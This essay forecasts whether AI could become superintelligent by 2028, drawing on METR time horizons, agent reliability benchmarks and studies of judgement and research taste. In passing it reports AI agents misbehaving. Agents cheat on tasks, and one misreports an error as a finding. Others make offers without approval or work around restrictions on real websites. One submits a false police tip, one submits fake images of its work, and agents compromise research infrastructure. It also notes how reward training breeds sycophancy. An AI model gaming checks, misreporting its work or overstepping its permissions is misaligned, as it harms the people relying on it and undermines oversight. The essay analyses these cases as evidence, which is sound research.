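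A deeper problem, which would remain even if the timing were perfect, is that tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks directly from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose at all. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the steady pattern continues beyond 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again, so that models advance quickly, or rise steeply and delay them for years.

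### Does the trend hold outside software?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons also grew exponentially in these areas, but they started at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can handle a 27-hour programming task may manage only minutes-long tasks in another field. The method barely works in some fields. On questions about videos, for example, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed.

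The recent speed-up may also cover fewer kinds of work than the longer trend. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. For other work, the old doubling time of seven months could be a better guess than 3.6 months.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real programming, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Kwa and colleagues rated many of their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, so messiness seems to delay progress without stopping it, but the delay may be long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80%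 success with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those multiples are less certain because Naam derived the benchmark figures from ECI scores, not from METR's own tests.

### Extending the trend to the end of 2028

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

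27 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours.

METR's update on 20 November 2026 came about 13 months before the end of 2027 and about 25 months before the end of 2028. A working month is about 167 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of 2027 | about 100 hours | about 350 hours |
| Horizon at the end of 2028 | about 330 hours (two working months) | about 3,500 hours (nearly two working years) |
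| Horizon reaches one working month | June 2028 | September 2027 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected horizons to pass one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Even the projection in the slower column now reaches that point before late 2028, because faster growth since March 2025 has put models well ahead of the old trend.

Errors in the horizon itself make little difference to these dates. If the true horizon in November was 2.3 times lower, models would reach each milestone about four months later on the faster trend and about eight months later on the slower one. Errors in the doubling time matter more because they compound. If the doubling time were 10% longer than 3.6 months, the horizon at the end of 2028 would be about 2,300 hours, and if it were 10% shorter, the horizon would be about 6,100 hours.

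A larger uncertainty is whether growth will stay exponential. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four plausible curves to the larger set of results available in early 2026. All four matched the past data about equally well but made very different predictions. Statistical tests on the existing data therefore can't determine whether the horizon at the end of 2028 will be closer to 300 hours or 3,000, or higher than both. Choosing between the curves requires knowing what is causing the growth.

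*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, links the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, as the AI Futures Project does. Developers had spent little on it before, so they could increase the spending many times over at modest cost. They can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share of their computing budget, so the essay predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to the seven-month doubling time in 2027. The first half of that prediction looks wrong, since the November figure of 3.6 months is almost the same as the essay's 3.5. The argument about budgets still applies to 2027 and 2028, though AI that helped with its own development could shorten the doubling time further.

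### Why no horizon amounts to superintelligence

Suppose the faster trend holds and a model has a 3,500-hour horizon at the end of 2028. It would have about a 50% chance of completing a software project that would take one competent newcomer nearly two years, such as building a payroll system for a large company. Many ordinary engineers do this kind of work. A system that could do it in a week for very little money would be enormously valuable, but it would not have to be better than the best engineers, let alone much better.

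The scale can't measure such superiority, because it rates each task by how long a human takes to complete it. Kwa and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one person had completed. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, so its proof has no human completion time and can't be placed on METR's chart. A system that routinely did things beyond any human would exceed the scale's maximum, but so would one that only matched professionals on projects of every length.

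A model might reach that second point sooner than the trend suggests. Cotra points out that a one-hour job such as debugging a failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. People can usually split a month's work into parts, and nearly always do so with work that takes years. If long projects are made up of shorter ones, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to tackle projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it. Measured horizons would then rise sharply even if the underlying model had hardly improved. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. By March, though, agents had produced a working C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer,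 which Cotra estimates would take one person weeks or months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, which would give a shorter time for any project that people can divide among themselves.

For the argument about 2028, it is more useful to know what horizon would let AI take over AI research, but nobody has a good estimate. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from its predecessor on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. One guess, in the essay on time horizons, was that AI would need a horizon of about six months to double the speed of research inside AI companies. Yet METR estimated in its November study of Anthropic that progress there had already roughly doubled, when the best public models had horizons of about 27 hours. Anthropic's unreleased models may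 be better, but they would have to be far better to have a six-month horizon. The guess was probably much too high, and AI can apparently speed up research a great deal while people still do the parts that take longest.

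## How reliably do AI agents work without supervision?

METR's 27-hour horizon is the length of task that the best public models finish half the time. Few employers would accept that success rate from a person, because they would have to check all the work to find the failures. The chance of failure also grows when tasks depend on one another. An agent that succeeds at half its tasks will complete a chain of ten about once in a thousand attempts. Even an agent that succeeds at 95% of its tasks will complete a chain of twenty only 36% of the time.

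### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a very simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its chance of finishing then shrinks the way a radioactive sample does:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*),

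where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate *q* is *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this gives an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

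METR's estimates are less favourable than Ord's model predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, but METR estimated only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Metavert lists both horizons for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Their 80% horizons were 4 to 10 times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with 3 times in Ord's model. If the same range applies to the newest models, their 80% horizons are between 2.5 and 6.5 hours.

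The 50% and 80% horizons can also rank models differently. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons were only four minutes apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a longer 80% horizon than either, at about 90 minutes, although its 50% horizon was little more than half of Opus 4.6's. These figures are uncertain enough that the order could be wrong, but a record 50% horizon is clearly weak evidence that a model is the most dependable.

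Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during the task:

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 for AI models, which means that they fail most often near the start. One possible reason is that some tasks are harder per hour than others. Agents would fail the hard ones early, so those still going after several hours would mostly be easy. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the two models imply these horizons at higher success rates:

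| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The bottom row is little more than a guess. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Nobody has measured performance well at that level of reliability, which is the minimum for much useful work.

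People's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, with a *k* of about 0.37. If a person and an AI both had a 50% horizon of 27 hours, then by Hamilton's curve the AI would succeed more often on a 2.7-hour task (84% against 74%) but less often on a 270-hour task (6% against 20%). This may be because people are better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes. But the human data combine people of different ability, which would also flatten the curve.

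The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them isn't closing. If the faster trend continues to the end of 2028, the 50% horizon would be about 3,500 hours and the 80% horizon roughly 350 to 900 hours. The 99% horizon would be about 3 hours if *k* stays at 0.6 and about 50 hours if the failure rate is constant, so even on this trend agents might be highly dependable only on tasks that take a person between a morning and a week.

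Cheating inflates the measured horizons. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not settle on a figure for its horizon in June. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An employer would want to count cheating as failure, but would have to detect it first.

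### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish tasks its own researchers give them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI's September report explains how the company produced an earlier set of these estimates. An AI agent reviewed past sessions, estimating how long each task would have taken a person and judging whether the attempt had succeeded. The company left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months.

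Better models may not explain all of the rise in the success rate since March. Researchers also changed what they delegated. They may have learned which tasks agents can handle, which could have raised the rate even if the models hadn't improved. But if they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, that could have lowered it. Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the same agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

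A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies an unaided 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the gap exists because only attempts that needed no help were counted as successes, and part presumably because real research is messy. If the hourly failure rate were constant, success would fall from 46% to about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents managed 35%. Their results fit a *k* of about 0.4, close to the human value, though researchers may delegate long tasks only when they look unusually easy, which would inflate the success rate.

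Between March and October, the odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. At that rate, agents would reach 90% success in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029. Two data points can't support a forecast, and the change in what researchers delegated makes the comparison even weaker. But the extrapolation shows that even very fast improvement could leave agents short of 99% on half a day's research work at the end of 2028.

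### Freelance projects and office work

Outside AI companies, success rates on whole projects are lower. The Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026).

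That is a more than sixfold rise in under nine months, and newer models would probably score higher. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals, so the extra money may explain some of its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%. The time a project took the professional did not reliably predict whether agents would fail it, so time horizons measured on software tasks are of little use for predicting how agents will do on this kind of work.

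In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing a graphic, researching data centres and planning an experiment. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

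Some of the errors were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher could make the same mistake with the settings, but should become suspicious when a fifth of the results are blank.

Epoch repeated the test in November with the two models that top its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard for employees. However, the test is biased against AI. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models master them, the score will always understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

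Researchers can use simulated businesses to repeat the same working day and see whether an agent succeeds every time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a job in an invented organisation for a day, with other language models playing 482 colleagues across 100 tasks. The researchers deliberately made the technical work easy, and the difficulty lay in knowing whose approval the agent needed, what it could tell a customer and when to wait. To pass, an agent had to meet every requirement set for that day.

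The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68% of individual runs. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it passed 47 (50%) every time, 32 sometimes and 15 never. It therefore solved 79 tasks (84%) at least once. A company that saw it complete each of those 79 tasks once, and then relied on it for all of them, would have trusted it with 32 that it sometimes failed.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this property outcome consistency and distinguishes it from taking similar steps and using a similar amount of computation each time. An agent that always reached the right answer but took unpredictable steps would still be hard to audit.

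These tasks were harder than average office work, because Barres and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals who did the same jobs without AI help passed only 6% of their workdays, but they were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than normal. A separate benchmark, ORGWorld, gave a similar result for the best agent. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

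### Agents that overstep

In one CoworkerBench task, the agent works as a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. In two of its three runs, it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

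On average, agents met 93% of technically difficult requirements, but only 61% of those that called for discretion or fairness towards colleagues. When models had more time to reason, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something they should have refrained from only 10% less often.

General progress in AI may not quickly fix agents' failures to keep information confidential. Across 15 models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated strongly with performance on most requirements (0.87) but only weakly with keeping information confidential (0.30), though the second figure is based on just 36 requirements. The strongest models kept information confidential more often than the weakest, but still failed 31% of the time.

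Agents have also overstepped outside simulations. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police two months later. OpenAI had a more serious problem in July, when it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

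Such incidents may be rare per hour of work, but agents work many hours. In October, OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At that rate, in an organisation with 1,000 researchers, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 agent workdays would happen about every other day.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily make the work safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in human groups. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Results improved when one agent had explicit responsibility for safety, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for the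 team. Some unreliability therefore comes from how people organise agents, and companies could reduce it now without better models.

### Where agents succeed every time

Agents are already very dependable at some long and difficult tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether they could break into its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models succeeded without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from a few months earlier, had never succeeded.

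The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the agents extra access at the start. Those conditions make the result a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended company, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The result is evidence against the idea that errors pile up and make every long task unreliable. In a network without defenders, an agent can usually recover from a failed attempt by trying something else, and it can tell when it has succeeded.

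AI agents have made a similar jump in games. Slay the Spire is a strategy game that requires a long series of decisions, and in spring 2026 the best models struggled to win it at all. Mantell and Stewart report that by October, GPT-6 Astra was winning 98% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, where mistakes have worse consequences, it won only 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Agents' reliability at a task can therefore rise from almost zero to nearly perfect within months while they still fail most attempts at a harder version.

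### Can checking and retries make up the difference?

A company may be able to get reliable results from an unreliable agent by checking its work and retrying when it fails. If the checker is perfect, as it can be for mathematical proofs, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts.

Checking an agent's work partway through a task reduces how much it has to redo. In Ord's original model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 2.5% chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of work. If a perfect checker inspected the work after every hour and the agent could redo a faulty hour once, the chance of completing a 27-hour task would rise from 50% to 98%. The agent would do only about 2.5% more work.

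An agent's repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra were equally likely to pass every CoworkerBench task, at 68% per run, it would have passed 97% of them at least once in three tries. It actually passed 84%, because it kept failing the same 15 tasks. Retries help mainly with tasks that an agent sometimes gets right, rather than ones it consistently misunderstands. Running many copies in parallel has the same weakness, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

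AI models that check agents' work are a bigger problem. Barres and colleagues showed five models the records of 446 simulated workdays and asked whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five flagged only 22–38% of the failed days. When asked repeatedly about the two days with the unapproved offer to the advertiser, the models approved every time and often praised the offer itself.

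A checker like that improves reliability very little. If half of an agent's attempts are good and the checker approves all of these, along with 62–78% of the bad ones, only 56–62% of the approved work is good. Retrying until the checker approves doesn't change that percentage. For 99% of the approved work to be good, the checker would have to catch 99% of the bad attempts.

AI checkers do much better when people tell them exactly what to look for. When given the researchers' list of requirements for each task, CoworkerBench's AI judge agreed with human reviewers on about 95% of runs. When it was wrong, it always passed work that should have failed. But experts put a great deal of effort into writing these lists, and much ordinary work comes without one.

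Even imperfect checking can help. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back for changes. The Center for AI Safety believes this turned extra spending into better work. But when it tried replacing the human reviewers with AI, the AI overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model.

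People can do the checking instead, if it is quick enough. For a three-hour task that an agent completes 46% of the time, a researcher who checks the result in 20 minutes and redoes the failures from scratch spends just under two hours on average (20 minutes plus 54% of three hours), a saving of about a third. If checking takes longer than about 83 minutes (46% of three hours), doing the task without the agent is faster. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore speed up research considerably, but only while a person checks its work.

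None of these methods can undo an action that has already affected someone. Trying several versions and keeping the best one works for code, but not for emails that a customer has already received. A company can require a person to approve every message, payment or change to a live system before it takes effect, but then the work can go no faster than people can approve it.

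## Can AI do work whose success is hard to check?

Checking a model's work matters as much in training as in use. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so the model learns only what the scoring can detect. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding problem in the time a person takes to read one. A program cannot score judgement tasks this way, such as choosing a research direction or deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, because their success is ill-defined, slow to appear or a matter of expert opinion. AI that improved at code and mathematics but not at judgement tasks would never become superintelligent.

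### Training without an answer key

A developer can ask people for the score instead. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number *r* such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The main model then trains on the reward model's scores, because people are far too slow to supply enough ratings themselves. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), rating one objection to a short philosophical argument took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

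Training reinforces the qualities that the reward model overrates along with those it rates correctly. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and the random errors in their scores vary as much as their true quality does. With perfect scores, the highest-scoring answer would be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average one. With these scores, it would be only about 2.3 better, and half of its lead in score would be error. Systematic errors do more damage, since training can teach a model to trigger them every time. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cooper and colleagues note that a more powerful model could have worse judgement for this reason.

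AI judges have the same weakness. Most of the judges that reviewed CoworkerBench's simulated workdays missed more than half of the failures, so a model trained on their verdicts would be rewarded for most of the days it failed.

Sometimes success can be measured accurately, but only after a long delay. If it takes a year to find out whether a research direction is worthwhile, a company can try a thousand directions at once, but it will see results and adjust its training only about twice before the end of 2028.

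Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that the usual training methods still work when success is hard to check, but take longer. That seems right for work that experts can break down into a list of requirements, since CoworkerBench's AI judge was usually accurate when given one. It is less clearly right when experts can't say in advance what they are looking for.

### METR's judgement tasks

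Kinniment and colleagues at METR, who measured time horizons in November, also gave models judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks in its summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This takes judgement because an evaluation can run perfectly and still be worthless, for example if models can easily cheat on it or if nobody would learn anything from the result. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both verdicts can be true if the bar means competent work rather than an evaluation METR would want to run. That is the most likely reading, and it implies that models have improved a great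 deal in a year but still haven't produced a design worth using.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR appears to have used Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which was also among the tests that METR (2026) ran on Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset's original version contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and politics. Experts rated how central each critique's target was to the position, how successfully the critique attacked that target, whether its claims were correct, and how good it was overall. They only had to agree on whether a particular objection to, say, utilitarianism was any good, which is much easier than agreeing on whether utilitarianism is true.

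One argument is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave 0.95 or above to a better objection, that the second premise already includes the claim that her moral beliefs are true. Cooper and colleagues consider Claude's high rating of the first objection a typical failure, in which the model reached the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Putting worked examples in the prompt prevented some such errors.

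To compare a model with a person, the researchers look at pairs of critiques of the same position. If the person gave them overall ratings of *h*₁ and *h*₂, the model loses

|*h*₁ − *h*₂|

for ranking them the wrong way round, and nothing otherwise. Swapping an excellent critique with a worthless one costs nearly a full point, while swapping two mediocre ones costs very little.

Todd extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match human experts on this dataset in the first half of 2028. But the dataset could never show that a model had far surpassed them, because its scores measure agreement with six people. One of them, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the original 1,458 ratings. A model with much better philosophical judgement than Cooper would disagree with some of those ratings and lose marks.

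In June, METR (2026) also found that Claude Mythos 5 was better at coding than at judgement. In the same round of testing, it completed some software tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### Research taste

Research taste is the judgement that matters most for the 2028 argument. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is picking a problem worth solving, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to solve it. The latter includes designing experiments that can tell two explanations apart and interpreting ambiguous results. Both kinds save computing power, because researchers who start with the right experiment need to run fewer.

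Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used that saving to measure tactical taste. A model receives a research problem and designs a series of experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, carries them out and reports the results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a type of Nvidia AI chip, or after 120 hours by the clock. A model's taste compared with an expert's is then

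compute the expert used ÷ compute the model needs for the same score.

Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight problems, with at least two on each, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 chip-hours to match an expert who had used 40. Running it cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but even its lower end is above the expert standard.

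On TasteVal, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no acceleration and double every 14.6 months. Both can be true if additional computing adds less and less to the score, since a slightly better score would then take much more computing to reach. By the end of 2028, the multiplier would be about 9 at the older rate and more than 1,000 at the newer one. A multiplier of 1,000 would mean matching 40 hours of an expert's experiments with less than two and a half minutes of chip time. That is hard to believe, so the recent rate is at best a short burst, and eight problems are too few to tell how long it might last.

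Models are much worse at judging which projects are worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The answer key came from experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Even on the 92 pairs of proposals with the clearest preferences, other researchers agreed with the key only about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been close to guessing too. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions.

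The researchers' choices are themselves a weak standard. A commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about TastyBench, uses citations as a proxy for strategic taste, but researchers also cite papers because their topics are fashionable.

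*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature as of 2025, then measured how closely these matched the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The models did as well as people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That seems to conflict with TasteVal, where models excelled at the concrete part. The findings may differ because TasteVal's models saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while IdeaTaste's models had to commit to an idea in advance. IdeaTaste also counts a good proposal as a miss if nobody pursued it.

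The split between the two kinds of taste is clearer in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

An AI with this mix of skills could greatly speed up research with people choosing its goals. It would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher, which must choose goals better than the best human researchers do.

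### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

If ability at code and mathematics carried over to judgement tasks, companies might not need to train models much on those tasks. Models that lead on one kind of benchmark tend to lead on others, and Cooper and colleagues found that scores on philosophical arguments broadly followed models' general capabilities.

Todd adds examples from ordinary work. In March, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks on a demanding benchmark of realistic legal work, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January that AI's output was mostly "garbage". Four months later, he said agents were doing work in hours or days that usually took people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to passages by authors such as Ursula Le Guin more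 than half the time.

These examples show that progress extends beyond mathematics and code, but they are weaker evidence that skills carry over from those fields, because AI companies have good reason to train models directly on legal and financial work. Readers' votes also provide quick feedback, so a company can train a model to win them. A model that writes an appealing paragraph may not be able to sustain that quality through a novel.

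Other results suggest that skills transfer poorly to work that is hard to check. Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason before rating an argument usually didn't improve the ratings, even though longer reasoning had brought rapid gains in mathematics. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may differ. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on the research proposals in TASTE, despite being among the best models on general tests of agents.

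Gains can fail to carry over even within programming. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML, a programming benchmark where models must work without outside tools, though it had too little older data to rule one out. Epoch suggests the reason may be that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without tools. If skills are that sensitive to the format of a task, it is less safe to assume they will carry over to medicine or diplomacy.

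Todd thinks AI is only "a couple of years behind" on tasks that are harder to check. That lag will stay the same only if AI improves at messy work about as fast as it does at tidy work. Naam points to data suggesting that the lag is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete for its staff at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. However, four months is a short period, and the staff may have changed what they asked for.

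Comparisons between released models can't isolate how much training on mathematics and code improves judgement, because developers change many things at once. A better test would be to give extra training of this kind to only one of two copies of a model, then compare them on judgement tasks. The present evidence fits the view that such training helps a lot on judgement tasks that resemble checkable ones, such as designing an experiment, and a little on others.

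### From AI research to every other field

Even if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), it would still have to turn this into AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more milestone of AI research. According to Tadepalli, people who dispute this argue that outside constraints, such as how fast anyone can collect data in other fields, would determine the speed of progress. Tadepalli finds the argument plausible but hasn't studied it closely, and notes that METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic contains no evidence about this step.

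AI research is an unusually convenient subject for an AI company. The experiments run on computers, many finish within days, and the company owns the records of its own work. A SAR trying to build an AI better than the best cancer specialists would need hospitals' records, and might wait years to learn whether a new treatment plan kept patients alive. Skilled negotiators leave even less to learn from, because nobody writes down most of what they notice.

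The usual way of forecasting such steps leaves out this waiting time. According to Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, *AI 2027* guesses that people would take 19 years to get from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, and that a SAR would make research 25 times faster. It then divides the first number by the second to get about nine months. Lunt objects that both numbers are little more than intuition. This criticism stands even though his own forecast, that language models would soon plateau, has done badly since.

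For medicine or law, the division itself is doubtful, because faster research doesn't make patients recover or courts rule any sooner. If a step requires *R* years of research at human speed and *W* years of waiting for results from the outside world, and AI makes the research *s* times faster, the total is

*T* = *R*/*s* + *W*.

If the step requires 18 years of research and one year of waiting, a 25-fold speed-up of the research shortens it to about 1.7 years. No speed-up of the research could bring it below one year. A SAR that appeared at the end of 2027 would then be too late to produce TED-AI by the end of 2028, let alone something better.

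One reply is that many outcomes are already known, since hospitals and courts hold records of millions of old cases. A company could hide how each case ended, ask a model to predict it, and score the prediction immediately. This would teach the model a lot about how cases are likely to end, but less about what to do differently, because the records mostly show what happened under the treatments and arguments that people chose.

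A SAR could also create new sources of feedback. A company could use CoworkerBench's simulated offices to train agents as well as test them, and could run thousands of these offices at once. However, an agent trained there would learn to satisfy simulated colleagues and AI judges that miss many mistakes.

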